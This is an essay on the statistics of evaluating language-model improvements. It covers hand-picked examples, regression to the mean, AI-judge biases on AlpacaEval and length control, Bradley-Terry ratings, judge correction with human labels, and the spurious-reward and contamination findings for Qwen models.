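Ji and colleagues print eight original answers next to Aligner's corrections but don't say how they chose the examples. The examples show what Aligner does in more detail than a score can. When a user asked how to hurt someone without being arrested, Alpaca-7B listed several ways, and Aligner replaced the list with advice to communicate respectfully. When a user demanded a social security number to steal an identity, Llama2-70B-Chat refused. Aligner copied most of the refusal, then advised the user to protect their own personal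 information.

Another correction is plainly worse than the original. Llama2-70B-Chat had given a sensible reply to someone proud of a homemade shelf, and the 13-billion-parameter Aligner added a long, rambling sentence at the end. The inclusion of this example suggests that Ji and colleagues didn't choose only flattering cases. Still, eight examples with no selection rule can't show how often Aligner rambles.

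Hand-picked examples can support almost any conclusion. Aligner-7B's corrections of Llama2-70B-Chat's answers on HarmfulQA won only 37% of the helpfulness comparisons. An author could still easily fill a page with wins, but three pairs drawn at random would all be wins only about 5% of the time.

Developers face the same problem when they inspect results for their own use. For *LLM Comparator*, Kahng, Wexler and colleagues (2024) talked to more than 20 people at a large technology company about how they compare models. Some read examples at random, while others sorted them by score and read the highest and lowest. Reading extreme cases is a quick way to find faults, but they aren't typical of the model's outputs.

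A random draw lets readers treat the examples as a small sample. If none of 20 randomly chosen corrections is harmful, the Wilson interval for the true rate of harmful corrections still extends to 16%. Researchers who want to show rarer failures can draw separately from the wins, ties and losses if they state how many answers are in each group.

Showing one answer per question may also misrepresent both systems. In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 researchers who use language models. One complained that a single output from model A could also have come from model B. Another had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand hundreds of times to find rare outputs.

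### Failures that disappear without a correction

Showing only bad original answers creates a problem that random selection among them doesn't solve. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of passing each of 200 questions. A researcher collects its 100 failures, asks the same questions again and changes nothing else. On average, half of the failures will now pass:

| | Second answer passes | Second answer fails |
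|---|---|---|
| **First answer passes** | 50 | 50 |
| **First answer fails** | 50 | 50 |

The overall score is still 50%, because as many answers went from pass to fail (top row) as from fail to pass (bottom row). A page of examples from only the bottom row would make the method appear to repair half of all failures. This is regression to the mean, in which cases selected for an extreme result tend to be less extreme when measured again, because chance contributed to the first result.

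The size of the effect depends on how much the model's answers to the same question vary. If the model always passed half of the questions and always failed the rest, no failures would pass on a second attempt. The share of failures that pass on a second attempt is the average of p(1 − p) divided by the average of 1 − p, where p is the chance of passing a question. For the original model in the 400-question example in the section on repeated sampling, this share is 0.17/0.50, or 34%.

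Inconsistent grading has a similar effect. If a judge gave a good answer a low score by mistake, a corrector could copy that answer word for word and appear to improve it when the judge graded it again.

The remedy is a resampled control. For each original answer, whether it passed or failed, researchers should ask the uncorrected model the same question again and grade the new answer the same way as the corrected one. Suppose a corrector repairs 70 of the 100 failures above and spoils 5 of the 100 passes. Among the failures, it beats resampling by only 20 points. Across all 200 questions, corrected answers pass 82.5% of the time and resampled answers 50%, a difference of 32.5 points. Much of that advantage comes from leaving good answers unchanged, which a test on failures alone would miss.

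*MatSciBench* (2025), a benchmark of materials science questions, shows how examining only wrong answers can mislead. When five models reviewed and revised their own answers, they improved 233 and worsened 342, and accuracy fell by 2.1%. A researcher who looked only at answers that were originally wrong would have seen the 233 improvements but none of the 342 answers that got worse. In about 70% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the main cause was that the model saw an error that wasn't there. Accuracy fell most on easy questions, where more of the original answers were right.

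Some studies report only how often poor answers improve. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), each model reconsidered 60 of its own answers. The recovery rate includes only first answers that scored 1 or below, so some of the recovery may be regression to the mean. The paper acknowledges a different weakness, that the models could still see the earlier conversation, and suggests giving the question and the instruction to reconsider together in a new session. Asking the question again without that instruction would show how many low scores recover by chance.

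A control also matters when researchers create the failures themselves. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong claim in a model's own reasoning and asked the model to check its work. They then repeated the test with the claim also presented as a stored memory. With this extra copy, the share of 30 mathematics cases in which Llama-3.3-70B explicitly rejected the error rose significantly, from 0% to 87%. For gpt-oss-20B, it rose from 77% to 93%, which was not a significant change. The two models would have looked similarly successful if only the second condition had been tested.

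### Tools for reading answers side by side

Before Kahng and colleagues built LLM Comparator, the people they talked to mostly read pairs of answers in spreadsheets, which are poorly suited to long texts. The tool shows two models' answers side by side, highlights the words they share, and adds an AI judge's score with a summary of its reasons. A histogram shows the scores for all the pairs. Each score compares two answers to the same prompt, so the histogram keeps the pairing that would be lost if each model's scores were plotted separately. Users can also see win rates for each type of prompt, or search for phrases that are more common in one model's answers.

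More than 400 people at Google used the tool in its first three months. Kahng and colleagues watched six users analyse their own results. One searched for "I'm sorry" to find refusals. Another hid the judge's scores and tried to predict them while reading, which is a good way to avoid being influenced by the scores. The study shows how people form hypotheses with the tool, but it didn't test whether their conclusions were right. A pattern found by searching through hundreds of answers needs checking on new ones.

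The summaries can also hide disagreement. If the judge rates a pair six times and prefers model A in four of them, the tool summarises only the reasons for preferring A. Users have to open the detailed results to read the reasons for the other two ratings.

Later tools serve more specialised purposes:

- *BehaviorBox* (2025) automatically searches for kinds of text that one model predicts better than another, mostly at the level of single words.
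- *Lexara* (2026) compares expected and actual outputs from models that produce charts. One user noticed that two charts looked the same although their match score was below 100, and a comparison of the underlying code helped explain such mismatches.
- *LLMbench* (Berry, 2026) lets scholars annotate two models' answers in adjacent panels and inspect the probabilities behind the words.

Reif and colleagues built GROVE, a tool that merges many outputs into one graph, where shared phrases form a single path and differences appear as branches. In three experiments with 40 to 47 participants each, they compared the graph with a plain list of outputs. People judged more accurately which of two sets was more varied with the graph, but they were better at finding specific differences with the list. The graph could therefore help show whether a corrector gives every user much the same answer, while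 the list would be better for finding what the corrector added or removed. The graph works best for short outputs with a similar structure, so it would probably suit refusals better than long advice.

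## Win rates decided by an AI judge

Many reported alignment gains depend on which of two answers an AI judge prefers. AlpacaEval, which contains 805 everyday instructions, is a well-documented benchmark that works this way. Ji and colleagues reported a gain from Aligner on it.

### How AlpacaEval compares two answers

The tested model and a fixed reference model each answer the same 805 instructions. For each instruction, an AI judge reads both answers and gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which a November 2023 preview of GPT-4 Turbo is both the reference and the judge. A run costs less than $10 and takes a few minutes, according to *AlpacaEval*, the software's documentation page on PyPI.

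Judges can favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. AlpacaEval shows the two answers in random order, so this bias doesn't help either model on average, but it still adds noise. Answer swapping removes more of the noise by running each comparison in both orders and averaging the verdicts. If two models' answers are equally good and the judge always picks the first, random order gives wins and losses that average about 50%, while swapping gives exactly 50% on every instruction. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) found in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* that swapping countered order bias better than random order for stronger judges, with reductions of 17% to 44%.

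Neither method recovers a preference missing from the judge's verdicts. If position alone decides a third of the verdicts, a true win rate of 65% shows up as 60%.

### How longer answers came to win

AlpacaEval's developers knew early on that the judge was biased toward long answers. When one answer was clearly longer, the original GPT-4 judge chose it 68% of the time. They did not correct for this at first because their paid human raters chose the longer answer 64% of the time. A rule that always picks the longer answer agreed with the majority of human raters on 62% of instructions, close to the 66% for a single human rater.

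The bias became more serious once developers started competing for places on a public leaderboard. Dubois and colleagues showed how easily a model could gain by changing its length. They asked several models either to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, and compared the win rates with those for the standard prompt:

| Model | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023), unadjusted | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
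| The same, adjusted for length | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1, unadjusted | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

One sentence in the prompt could move GPT-4 Turbo's unadjusted win rate by 41 points, far more than most alignment methods claim to achieve.

### The regression behind the adjusted win rate

The length-controlled win rate answers a counterfactual question: how often would the model win if its answers were as long as the reference model's? Dubois and colleagues estimate this with a logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a win from three terms:

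log-odds of a win = model term + c × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction term

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of winning to the probability of losing. The model term is the tested model's general advantage over the reference. The instruction term lets that advantage vary with how hard each instruction is for the reference. The coefficient c measures how strongly length affects the judge's verdicts on this model. The tanh function levels off at 1 and −1, so extra length matters less as the length difference grows.

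After fitting the regression, the analyst sets the length term to zero, predicts the probability of a win on each instruction and averages the results. In an invented example that ignores the instruction term, a model has a model term of −0.2 and a c of 0.8. If its answers are one standard deviation longer than the reference's, the length term is 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61. The log-odds of a win are then −0.2 + 0.61 = 0.41, a win rate of 60%. Without the length term, the log-odds are −0.2, a win rate of 45%.

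The adjustment can create a new way to cheat. A developer could cut most answers to a few characters and leave only the best ones at full length. The regression would then attribute the losses to length and predict a high win rate at equal length. This trick raised the score of a set of GPT-4 answers from 3.7% to 25.9%. Dubois and colleagues added a penalty that keeps c small unless the data strongly support a larger value, which reduced the manipulated score to 12.2%.

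Equal length is also not always the right comparison. If a model's answers are longer because they contain useful information, the adjustment may remove part of a real improvement. And it leaves other weaknesses in place. The highest adjusted score in the last official results, from December 2024, is 86.5%, and it belongs to an entry called NullModel that was built to show how to game the benchmark, as the software company Klu notes in Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*

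### Agreement with human rankings

Dubois and colleagues compared the model rankings before and after the adjustment with the ranking from public votes on Chatbot Arena. They measured agreement with the Spearman correlation, which equals 1 when two rankings are identical. Across 38 models, the correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 after the adjustment. The increase had a p-value of 0.07, which is suggestive evidence that the adjusted ranking agrees better with human votes.

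The correlation also depends on which models are ranked. LMSYS (2024), the group behind Chatbot Arena, calculated a correlation of 0.91 for 20 top models, which are harder to rank because they are closer in ability. Even a correlation of 0.98 is weak evidence that a small gain is real. It shows that the judge can rank models whose win rates range from a few per cent to 50%. In a before-and-after study, the judge must distinguish two versions of one model that may differ by a few points.

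### A gain of 3.3 points through a shared reference

Ji and colleagues report that Aligner-2B raised GPT-4 Turbo's length-controlled win rate from 55.0% to 58.3%, above GPT-4o's 57.5%. They label this a "community report". On AlpacaEval, a result counts as verified only if a maintainer has generated the answers and run the evaluation, and the maintainers do this only for models in the top five.

The upstream model was apparently the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, for which Klu lists the same 55.0%. Its win rate before adjusting for length was 46.1%, so the adjustment alone added almost 9 points, nearly three times the gain attributed to Aligner.

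Ji and colleagues state the two win rates without standard errors. For comparable entries, Wizwand's *Instruction Following on AlpacaEval LC 2.0*, a collection of published scores, lists standard errors of mostly 1.3 to 1.65 points, with 1.47 for GPT-4o. If both of Ji and colleagues' figures have a standard error of 1.47, the uncertainty in the gain depends on the correlation between the two systems' results on the same instructions:

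| Correlation | Standard error of the gain (points) | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 | −0.8 to +7.4 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | +0.4 to +6.2 | 2.5% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | +1.5 to +5.1 | 0.04% |

The gain is significant if the correlation is above about 0.34. The correlation is probably that high, because both systems answer the same instructions and are compared with the same reference answers. If the reference model answers one instruction badly, both systems are likely to win there, and the paired difference cancels this out. Aligner also copies parts of many answers, which probably raises the correlation further. But the lead of 0.8 points over GPT-4o would be significant only with a correlation above 0.96, which is implausible for two different models.

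Per-instruction results would answer this question. According to the PyPI page, everyone who submits a model should include its answers and the judge's verdict on each one. With these files for both systems, an analyst could resample the 805 instructions, refit both length regressions on each sample and measure how much the difference varies. Generating several new answers to each instruction would also show how much of the gain comes from prediction noise.

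AlpacaEval tests how well a model follows instructions and does not measure harm, so even a precisely measured gain of 3.3 points would be evidence only about helpfulness.

### Turning wins into ratings

Two scores against a reference model don't show how often Aligner's version would beat the original answer in a direct comparison. Predicting that requires a model of how wins against different opponents relate to one another. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each system a positive strength:

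P(A beats B) = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

If A, B and C have strengths of 4, 2 and 1, A beats B two times in three, B beats C two times in three, and A beats C four times in five. Analysts choose the strengths that make the observed wins most probable. Leaderboards usually convert the strengths to the Elo scale used in chess, on which a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time. The model term in Dubois and colleagues' regression has the same form, since it is the difference between the logarithms of two strengths.

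The basic model does not allow for ties. Chatbot Arena counted each tie as half a win and half a loss, which discards information. For example, 45 wins, 150 ties and 5 losses give the same rating as 120 wins, no ties and 80 losses. Both count as 120 wins out of 200, a lead of 70 Elo points.

*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) describes two older extensions that predict ties directly. In the Rao-Kupper model, the judge declares a tie when the difference in quality falls below a threshold. The Davidson model adds a separate tie term, which is largest when the strengths are equal. In this model, the ratio of wins to losses determines the rating, so the record with 150 ties gives a lead of about 380 points, not 70. On Chatbot Arena data, both extensions mispredicted ties by more than 10% because they use one tie setting for every pair.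 Ameli and colleagues let the setting vary between pairs, which reduced the error about a hundredfold.

Bradley-Terry ratings cannot represent circular preferences. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a 60% win rate, no ranking matches all three results. The Bradley-Terry model gives A, B and C the same strength and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair.

Xu and colleagues looked for such circles in AlpacaEval. They had a judge compare three models' answers to each instruction, two at a time. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the preferences were circular on 4% to 8% of instructions, most often when the three models were similar in ability. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, they were circular on 21% to 23%, barely below the 25% expected from picking winners at random. Order bias caused some but not all of the circles.

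When Xu and colleagues averaged over all instructions, they found no case among 20 models where A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. But the sizes of the win rates were inconsistent enough that the ranking depended on the reference model, and it changed when they replaced Claude 3 Opus with Llama 3 70B. Comparing every model with every other and fitting Bradley-Terry ratings raised the ranking's Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.950 to 0.964. To reduce the number of comparisons, they also devised a tournament that places a new model among 20 others by matching it against about 5 of them.

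For a before-and-after study, a direct comparison between the two versions is simpler and avoids the assumption that preferences line up across opponents.

### A judge's preference for its own style

Judges also tend to prefer answers that resemble their own. Dubois and colleagues had three models judge the same leaderboard. Each row below gives one judge's win rates for four models against the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo.

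| Judge | Claude 3 Opus | Mistral Large | GPT-4 (June 2023) | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4% | 32.7% | 30.2% | 19.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3% | 28.2% | 20.5% | 16.7% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 45.5% | 34.3% | 28.9% |

Claude 3 Opus scored itself higher than GPT-4 Turbo scored it, but scored the other three models lower. Mistral Large scored every model higher than GPT-4 Turbo did, with the largest increase for itself. Dubois and colleagues stress that all three judges ranked the models in the same order, and that Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large both rated GPT-4 Turbo's answers above their own.

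That is reassuring about large differences between models, but less so about the size of a gain, because Claude 3 Opus led Mistral Large by 2 points with one judge and 15 with another. Aligner's 3.3-point gain was measured by a single judge, a GPT-4 model, and GPT-4 also wrote many of the corrections that Aligner was trained on.

### A narrow interval around a false gain

More questions average out random errors in a judge's verdicts, but they don't remove a systematic preference. Suppose a new version of a model gives answers that people like exactly as much as the old ones, so its true win rate is 50%. The new version also ends its answers with a neat summary. On 8% of prompts, the summary makes the judge choose the new answer, and on the rest it picks either answer with equal probability. The expected win rate is 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.5 = 54%. If the measured win rate equals this expected value,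 the intervals are:

| Prompts | Measured win rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54% | 44.2% to 63.8% |
| 805 | 54% | 50.6% to 57.4% |
| 10,000 | 54% | 53.0% to 55.0% |

With 100 prompts, the interval still contains the true value of 50%. With 805, the false gain is statistically significant, and with 10,000 it looks certain. Asking the judge again or sampling more answers would narrow the interval around the same wrong value.

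The tests on PyPI show roughly how large the two kinds of error are. For each of about 650 instructions, the developers collected four verdicts from people and four from the original GPT-4 judge. A single GPT-4 verdict differed from GPT-4's usual choice about 15% of the time, while a single person's verdict differed from the usual human choice 34% of the time. GPT-4 was much more consistent than the people, but its usual choice differed from theirs on 28% of instructions. This figure somewhat overstates the systematic disagreement, because the majority of four people is itself uncertain, but it still shows that a consistent judge can make systematic errors.

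### Correcting a judge with human labels

People can label a small sample of answers to measure the judge's errors, and analysts can use the result to correct a much larger set of AI verdicts. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, do this for safety tests in which each answer passes or fails. Human labels provide two rates: the share of real failures that the judge flags (the true positive rate, TPR) and the share of acceptable answers that it flags by mistake (the false positive rate, FPR). The judge's overall flag rate is then:

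flag rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true failure rate

Suppose a developer wants to show that a model fails less than 25% of the time. People label 100 of its answers, 25 as failures and 75 as acceptable. The judge flags 22 of the failures and 6 of the acceptable answers, so its true positive rate (TPR) is 88% and its false positive rate (FPR) is 8%. If the model's true failure rate were 25%, the judge would flag 8% + (88% − 8%) × 25% = 28% of answers.

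Feng and colleagues lower the threshold from 28% to allow for uncertainty in the TPR, the FPR and the flag rate, which are all estimates. With 10,000 AI verdicts and a 5% risk of wrongly passing a model, their formula gives a threshold of 23.2%. The next table converts this into a true failure rate and compares it with two alternatives.

| Evidence | Estimated failure rate needed to pass |
|---|---|
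| 100 human labels only | below 17.9% |
| 100 human labels and 10,000 AI verdicts | below 19.1% |
| 10,000 AI verdicts with the judge's error rates known exactly | below 24.1% |

In this example, adding the 10,000 AI verdicts makes the test only slightly less demanding than it is with the 100 human labels alone. About 98% of the remaining variance comes from uncertainty about the judge's error rates, so adding human labels would help far more than adding AI verdicts. Feng and colleagues call the distance between the last two rows the "oracle gap". If the judge is poor enough, their method does worse than ignoring the judge.

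Prediction-powered inference, an alternative, takes the judge's average over the large set and adds the average difference between human and AI scores on the labelled sample, without estimating the two error rates separately. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that versions of it often detect more than their own method does, but they prefer their own because it shows what kind of mistakes a judge makes.

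The correction's benefit also depends on how often the judge and people agree on individual answers. In the example with the neat summaries, they agree only half the time. With 200 human verdicts, the basic correction would remove the false gain on average, but its standard error would be about 5 points, compared with 3.5 for the human verdicts alone. Versions of the correction that give less weight to an uninformative judge avoid this loss of precision.

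For a before-and-after comparison, people need to label answers from both versions of the model. Suppose the true failure rate is 20% before and after training, but the new version's politer tone lowers the judge's FPR from 8% to 4%. With a TPR of 88%, the flag rate falls from 24% to 20.8%, and the model appears safer. Correcting the new flag rate with the old error rates would still show a false improvement.

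### How reliable judges are for alignment traits

Evidence from ordinary instructions may not apply to traits such as power-seeking or willingness to cause harm. In the October 2026 study of harmful medical advice, Kaplan checked an AI judge on 60 replies. The judge agreed with reviewers on 96% of the replies that took a clear position. An AI assistant reviewed all 60 replies and Kaplan reviewed only 20, so this is largely a comparison between two AI systems. The judge also agreed with reviewers about whether a model had refused a harmful request on 71 of 72 replies (Wilson interval 93% to 100%).

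Subtle harm was harder to recognise. Kaplan gave the judge a correct and a harmful published answer to each of 200 medical questions. It labelled every correct answer safe but identified only 77% of the harmful ones. The judge was also unreliable on replies that answered the wrong question, such as those about the user's situation when the question was about the model's own behaviour. It assigned these to one of the usual categories anyway.

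These error rates limit Kaplan's argument that a judge's constant biases cancel in a before-and-after comparison. By Feng and colleagues' formula, the FPR cancels, but the measured change is still the true change multiplied by TPR − FPR. With reasoning turned off, Kaplan's Qwen model gave advice that the judge rated harmful in 0% of answers after training on correct advice and 54% after training on harmful advice. If the judge flags 77% of harmful answers and no harmless ones, the true increase is about 70 percentage points. This correction is approximate because the 77% comes from published answers, and the judge may be better or worse at detecting a fine-tuned model's own mistakes.

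## Random rewards that improved one model family

Mathematics problems with a single correct answer can be graded without an AI judge, but a gain measured on them may still have little to do with the method that seems to have caused it. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model with random rewards and raised its score on the MATH-500 mathematics test by 21 points. Models from other developers mostly gained nothing from the same training.

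### Five ways to reward an answer

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on problems whose answers software can check. Shao and colleagues used a common algorithm for this, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which repeats four steps:

1. The model writes 16 answers to a problem.
2. Software gives each answer a reward of 1 if its final result is correct and 0 if it isn't.
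3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's "advantage".
4. Training makes the words in answers with a positive advantage more probable, and the words in the others less probable.

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of +1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58.

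To see how much the correctness of the reward matters, Shao and colleagues changed only the rule in step 2. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model scored 49.4% before training.

| Reward | Which answers earn it | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Those that match the known answer | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those that match the most common of 64 answers from the untrained model | +27.1 |
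| Incorrect | Those that match a majority answer known to be wrong | +24.1 |
| Random | Half of all answers, by chance | +21.4 |
| Format | Those that put a final answer in a box, right or wrong | +13.8 |

The random reward is a sham intervention, like a placebo in a drug trial. The model goes through the same training on the same problems, but the rewards contain no information. Correct rewards raised the model's score by 29.1 points, only 7.7 more than random rewards did. Researchers who compared the trained model only with the untrained one would have credited the whole gain to the correct answers.

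The incorrect reward is less clearly a sham. Shao and colleagues suggest that many wrong labels are close to the right answer, so they may still reward mostly sound reasoning.

Shao and colleagues then trained eight more models. Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen2.5 models clearly improved with every reward except the random one. Two OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI, improved substantially only with correct rewards. Meta's Llama models mostly stayed flat or got worse with the random, incorrect and format rewards. Two published training methods also worked on Qwen models but, with few exceptions, not on the others. One trains a model on its own majority answers, and the other trains it on a single solved problem.

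### Reasoning in code

Shao and colleagues attribute the improvement to habits the models already had, which training brought out. Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers contained Python code. The model couldn't run the code, so it predicted the output. It was right in 60.9% of answers with code and 28.0% of those without. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%.

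If accuracy with code and accuracy without code had each stayed the same, this shift would have raised the score to 0.956 × 60.9 + 0.044 × 28.0 = 59.5%, a gain of 10 points. This is about half the total gain with the random reward.

Shao and colleagues also tested the habit directly. They made each model begin its answer with a sentence announcing that it would use Python, without any training:

| Model | Usual prompt | Forced to start with Python |
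|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8% | 15.2% |
| OLMo2-7B | 9.0% | 7.8% |

Using code in answers helps the mathematics model and harms the other three. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B used code in 92% of its answers but did better without it. When training improved this model, 94% of the gain came from questions on which it stopped using code.

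Code cannot fully explain the gains. When Shao and colleagues stopped rewarding answers that contained code, the format reward no longer helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the reward for incorrect answers raised its MATH-500 score as much as before. A reward for not repeating text also improved the Qwen2.5-Math models but did little for the other models.

### Why random rewards might not cancel out

Shao and colleagues propose that clipping stops the effects of random rewards from cancelling out over many problems. Without it they should cancel, because a random reward is as likely to favour a good answer as a bad one. Clipping limits how far one round of training can move the probability of each token, in their experiments to between 20% below and 20% above its old value. Once a token's probability passes the upper limit, the algorithm ignores further rewards for that token but still applies penalties,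 so random rewards push the probability back down on average.

A token with a probability of 2% reaches its upper limit at 2.4%. For a token with a probability of 85%, the limit would be 102%, which it can never reach, so this downward push never affects it. Random rewards would therefore favour whatever the model already tended to write. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, training with clipping produced consistent gains over several runs. Training without clipping produced no gain on average, though individual runs varied widely and a few reached high scores.

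Other researchers got different results from the same model. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that GRPO with random rewards raised the score in one training run and lowered it in another. Two algorithms without clipping or similar shortcuts left the score flat, as theory predicts. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the training several times with Shao and colleagues' settings and found that scores sometimes fell with clipping and often rose without it.

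Chen, Li and colleagues also observed that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the ordinary training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. Clipping could still be the cause, because with random rewards the ordinary signal is mostly noise that cancels over hundreds of steps, while even a small consistent bias adds up. The cause is unsettled, but these conflicting results show that a single training run is poor evidence of a reward's effect.

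### Test questions in the pretraining data

Another explanation is contamination, meaning that the model saw the test questions and their answers during its original training. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, checked for it by giving models only the first 60% of each question:

| Model and test | Completed the question word for word | Gave the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
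| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0% | 2.0% |

A model is unlikely to complete half of the questions word for word unless it has seen them before. The model could not do this on LiveMathBench, whose questions appeared after the model's release.

Wu and colleagues then trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, while random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain. This fits the contamination explanation, but other things changed besides the novelty of the questions. Long arithmetic expressions are a different kind of task from MATH-500, and the correct reward gave partial credit for nearly correct answers.

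Shao and colleagues' results on AIME, a math competition for strong secondary school students, are a closer comparison. On the 2024 questions, random and incorrect rewards each raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points. On the 2025 questions, written after the model's training data cutoff, rewards other than the correct one changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

The contamination and clipping explanations can both be true. A memorised answer is already probable, and Wu and colleagues argue that clipping makes it more probable. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also argues that training with spurious rewards activates memorised answers, and it locates the change in particular layers of the model. Its tests count a question as leaked if the model answered it wrongly before training and correctly afterwards, although some answers would change this way by chance.

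Chen, Li and colleagues disagree that contamination explains the gains. They found that random rewards also improved a Llama model trained on answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. In a run without clipping, its score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training broke down. A smaller Qwen2.5-Math model, which may also be contaminated, did not improve in the same way. The Llama result is good evidence that the effect is not unique to Qwen. But Chen, Li and colleagues acknowledge that both the original Llama model and its teacher showed signs of contamination on MATH-500, so their findings are weak evidence against contamination.

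They propose instead that strong models benefit because random rewards harm them less. If n of 16 answers are correct, the expected loss of useful signal is n(16 − n)/16, which is 4 when 8 answers are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But this formula also gives the total signal that correct rewards would have provided, so on average random rewards destroy all of it for strong and weak models alike. The formula therefore can't explain why a model would improve.

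### A starting score that was too low

A gain can also look large because the original model was tested badly. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with scores from standardised tests or from the models' developers. Most of the papers had substantially understated the starting score. In several, the trained model scored lower than the original did when properly tested.

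For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Chandak and colleagues cite a baseline score of 64.3% from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), on which Prabhu also worked. From that baseline, the random reward's final score of 70.8% is a gain of 6.5 points, and the format reward's 63.2% is a loss of 1.1 points. But better test settings might have raised the trained models' scores too, so finding the true gain requires testing the original and trained models under the same good settings.

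Shao and colleagues' own experiments with prompts show how unreliable the starting score was. These are Qwen2.5-Math-7B's scores before any training:

| Prompt | MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Qwen's default instructions | 49.4% |
| The words "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8% |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues' instructions | 61.6% |
| Instructions from SimpleRL-Zoo, another training study | 63.2% |
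| A paragraph of meaningless placeholder text | 68.8% |

The placeholder text improved the score by 19.4 points, almost as much as 300 steps of training with random rewards did, though other random texts did not always help. Answer extraction explains only part of the 19.4-point gain, because the share of answers the software could read rose by only 5.2 points, from 78.9% to 84.1%.

The model reached similar scores after training with the default prompt, the "Math Problem:" prompt or the SimpleRL-Zoo prompt, but its scores before training differed. The gain from correct rewards was therefore about 29 points with the default prompt but only about 15 with the SimpleRL-Zoo prompt. Wu and colleagues found a similar effect with the chat template, the fixed text that marks where a user's message begins and ends. Removing the template raised the untrained model's score so much that training with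 random rewards did little more than match that score.

Contamination and a weak baseline can both be present, since a better prompt may help a model recall a memorised answer. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues write that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen models without any real improvement in capability.

### Published gains on a 30-question test

Many studies of mathematical reasoning report results on AIME 2024, which has 30 questions, so each answer is worth 3.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine models on it repeatedly, then varied the settings:

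| What they changed | Change in a model's score (points) |
|---|---|
| Random seed only | Up to 15 |
| Temperature | Up to 15 |
| Top-p (how many unlikely words the model may choose from) | Up to 8 |
| Computer cluster | Up to 8 |
| Evaluation software | Usually 1 to 2 |

For one model, the software made a difference of 4.5 points, but that was only 4 answers out of 90 and could easily be chance.

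Changing only the random seed can produce a score gain large enough to publish. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, or about one and a half questions. Two runs of this unchanged model would differ by at least three questions, or 10 points, about one time in five. The developers of Open-RS, three models trained from it, had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests. In the re-evaluation, the three models scored 0.2, 2.6 and 1.0 points higher than the original on AIME 2024.

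Hochlehnert and colleagues retested many published models on the same software and hardware, using settings suited to each model and running each AIME test ten times. The table shows some of the averages, with each group's starting model in bold.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B** | 28.7% | 22.3% | 84.9% |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% | 21.3% | 85.1% |
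| FastCuRL | 36.3% | 27.0% | 87.9% |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% | 87.8% |
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B** | 20.7% | 8.7% | 64.3% |
| LIMR | 30.7% | 7.8% | 76.5% |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0% | 8.8% | 79.4% |
| **Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct** | 12.3% | 7.3% | 77.1% |
| OpenThinker | 30.5% | 26.0% | 88.3% |

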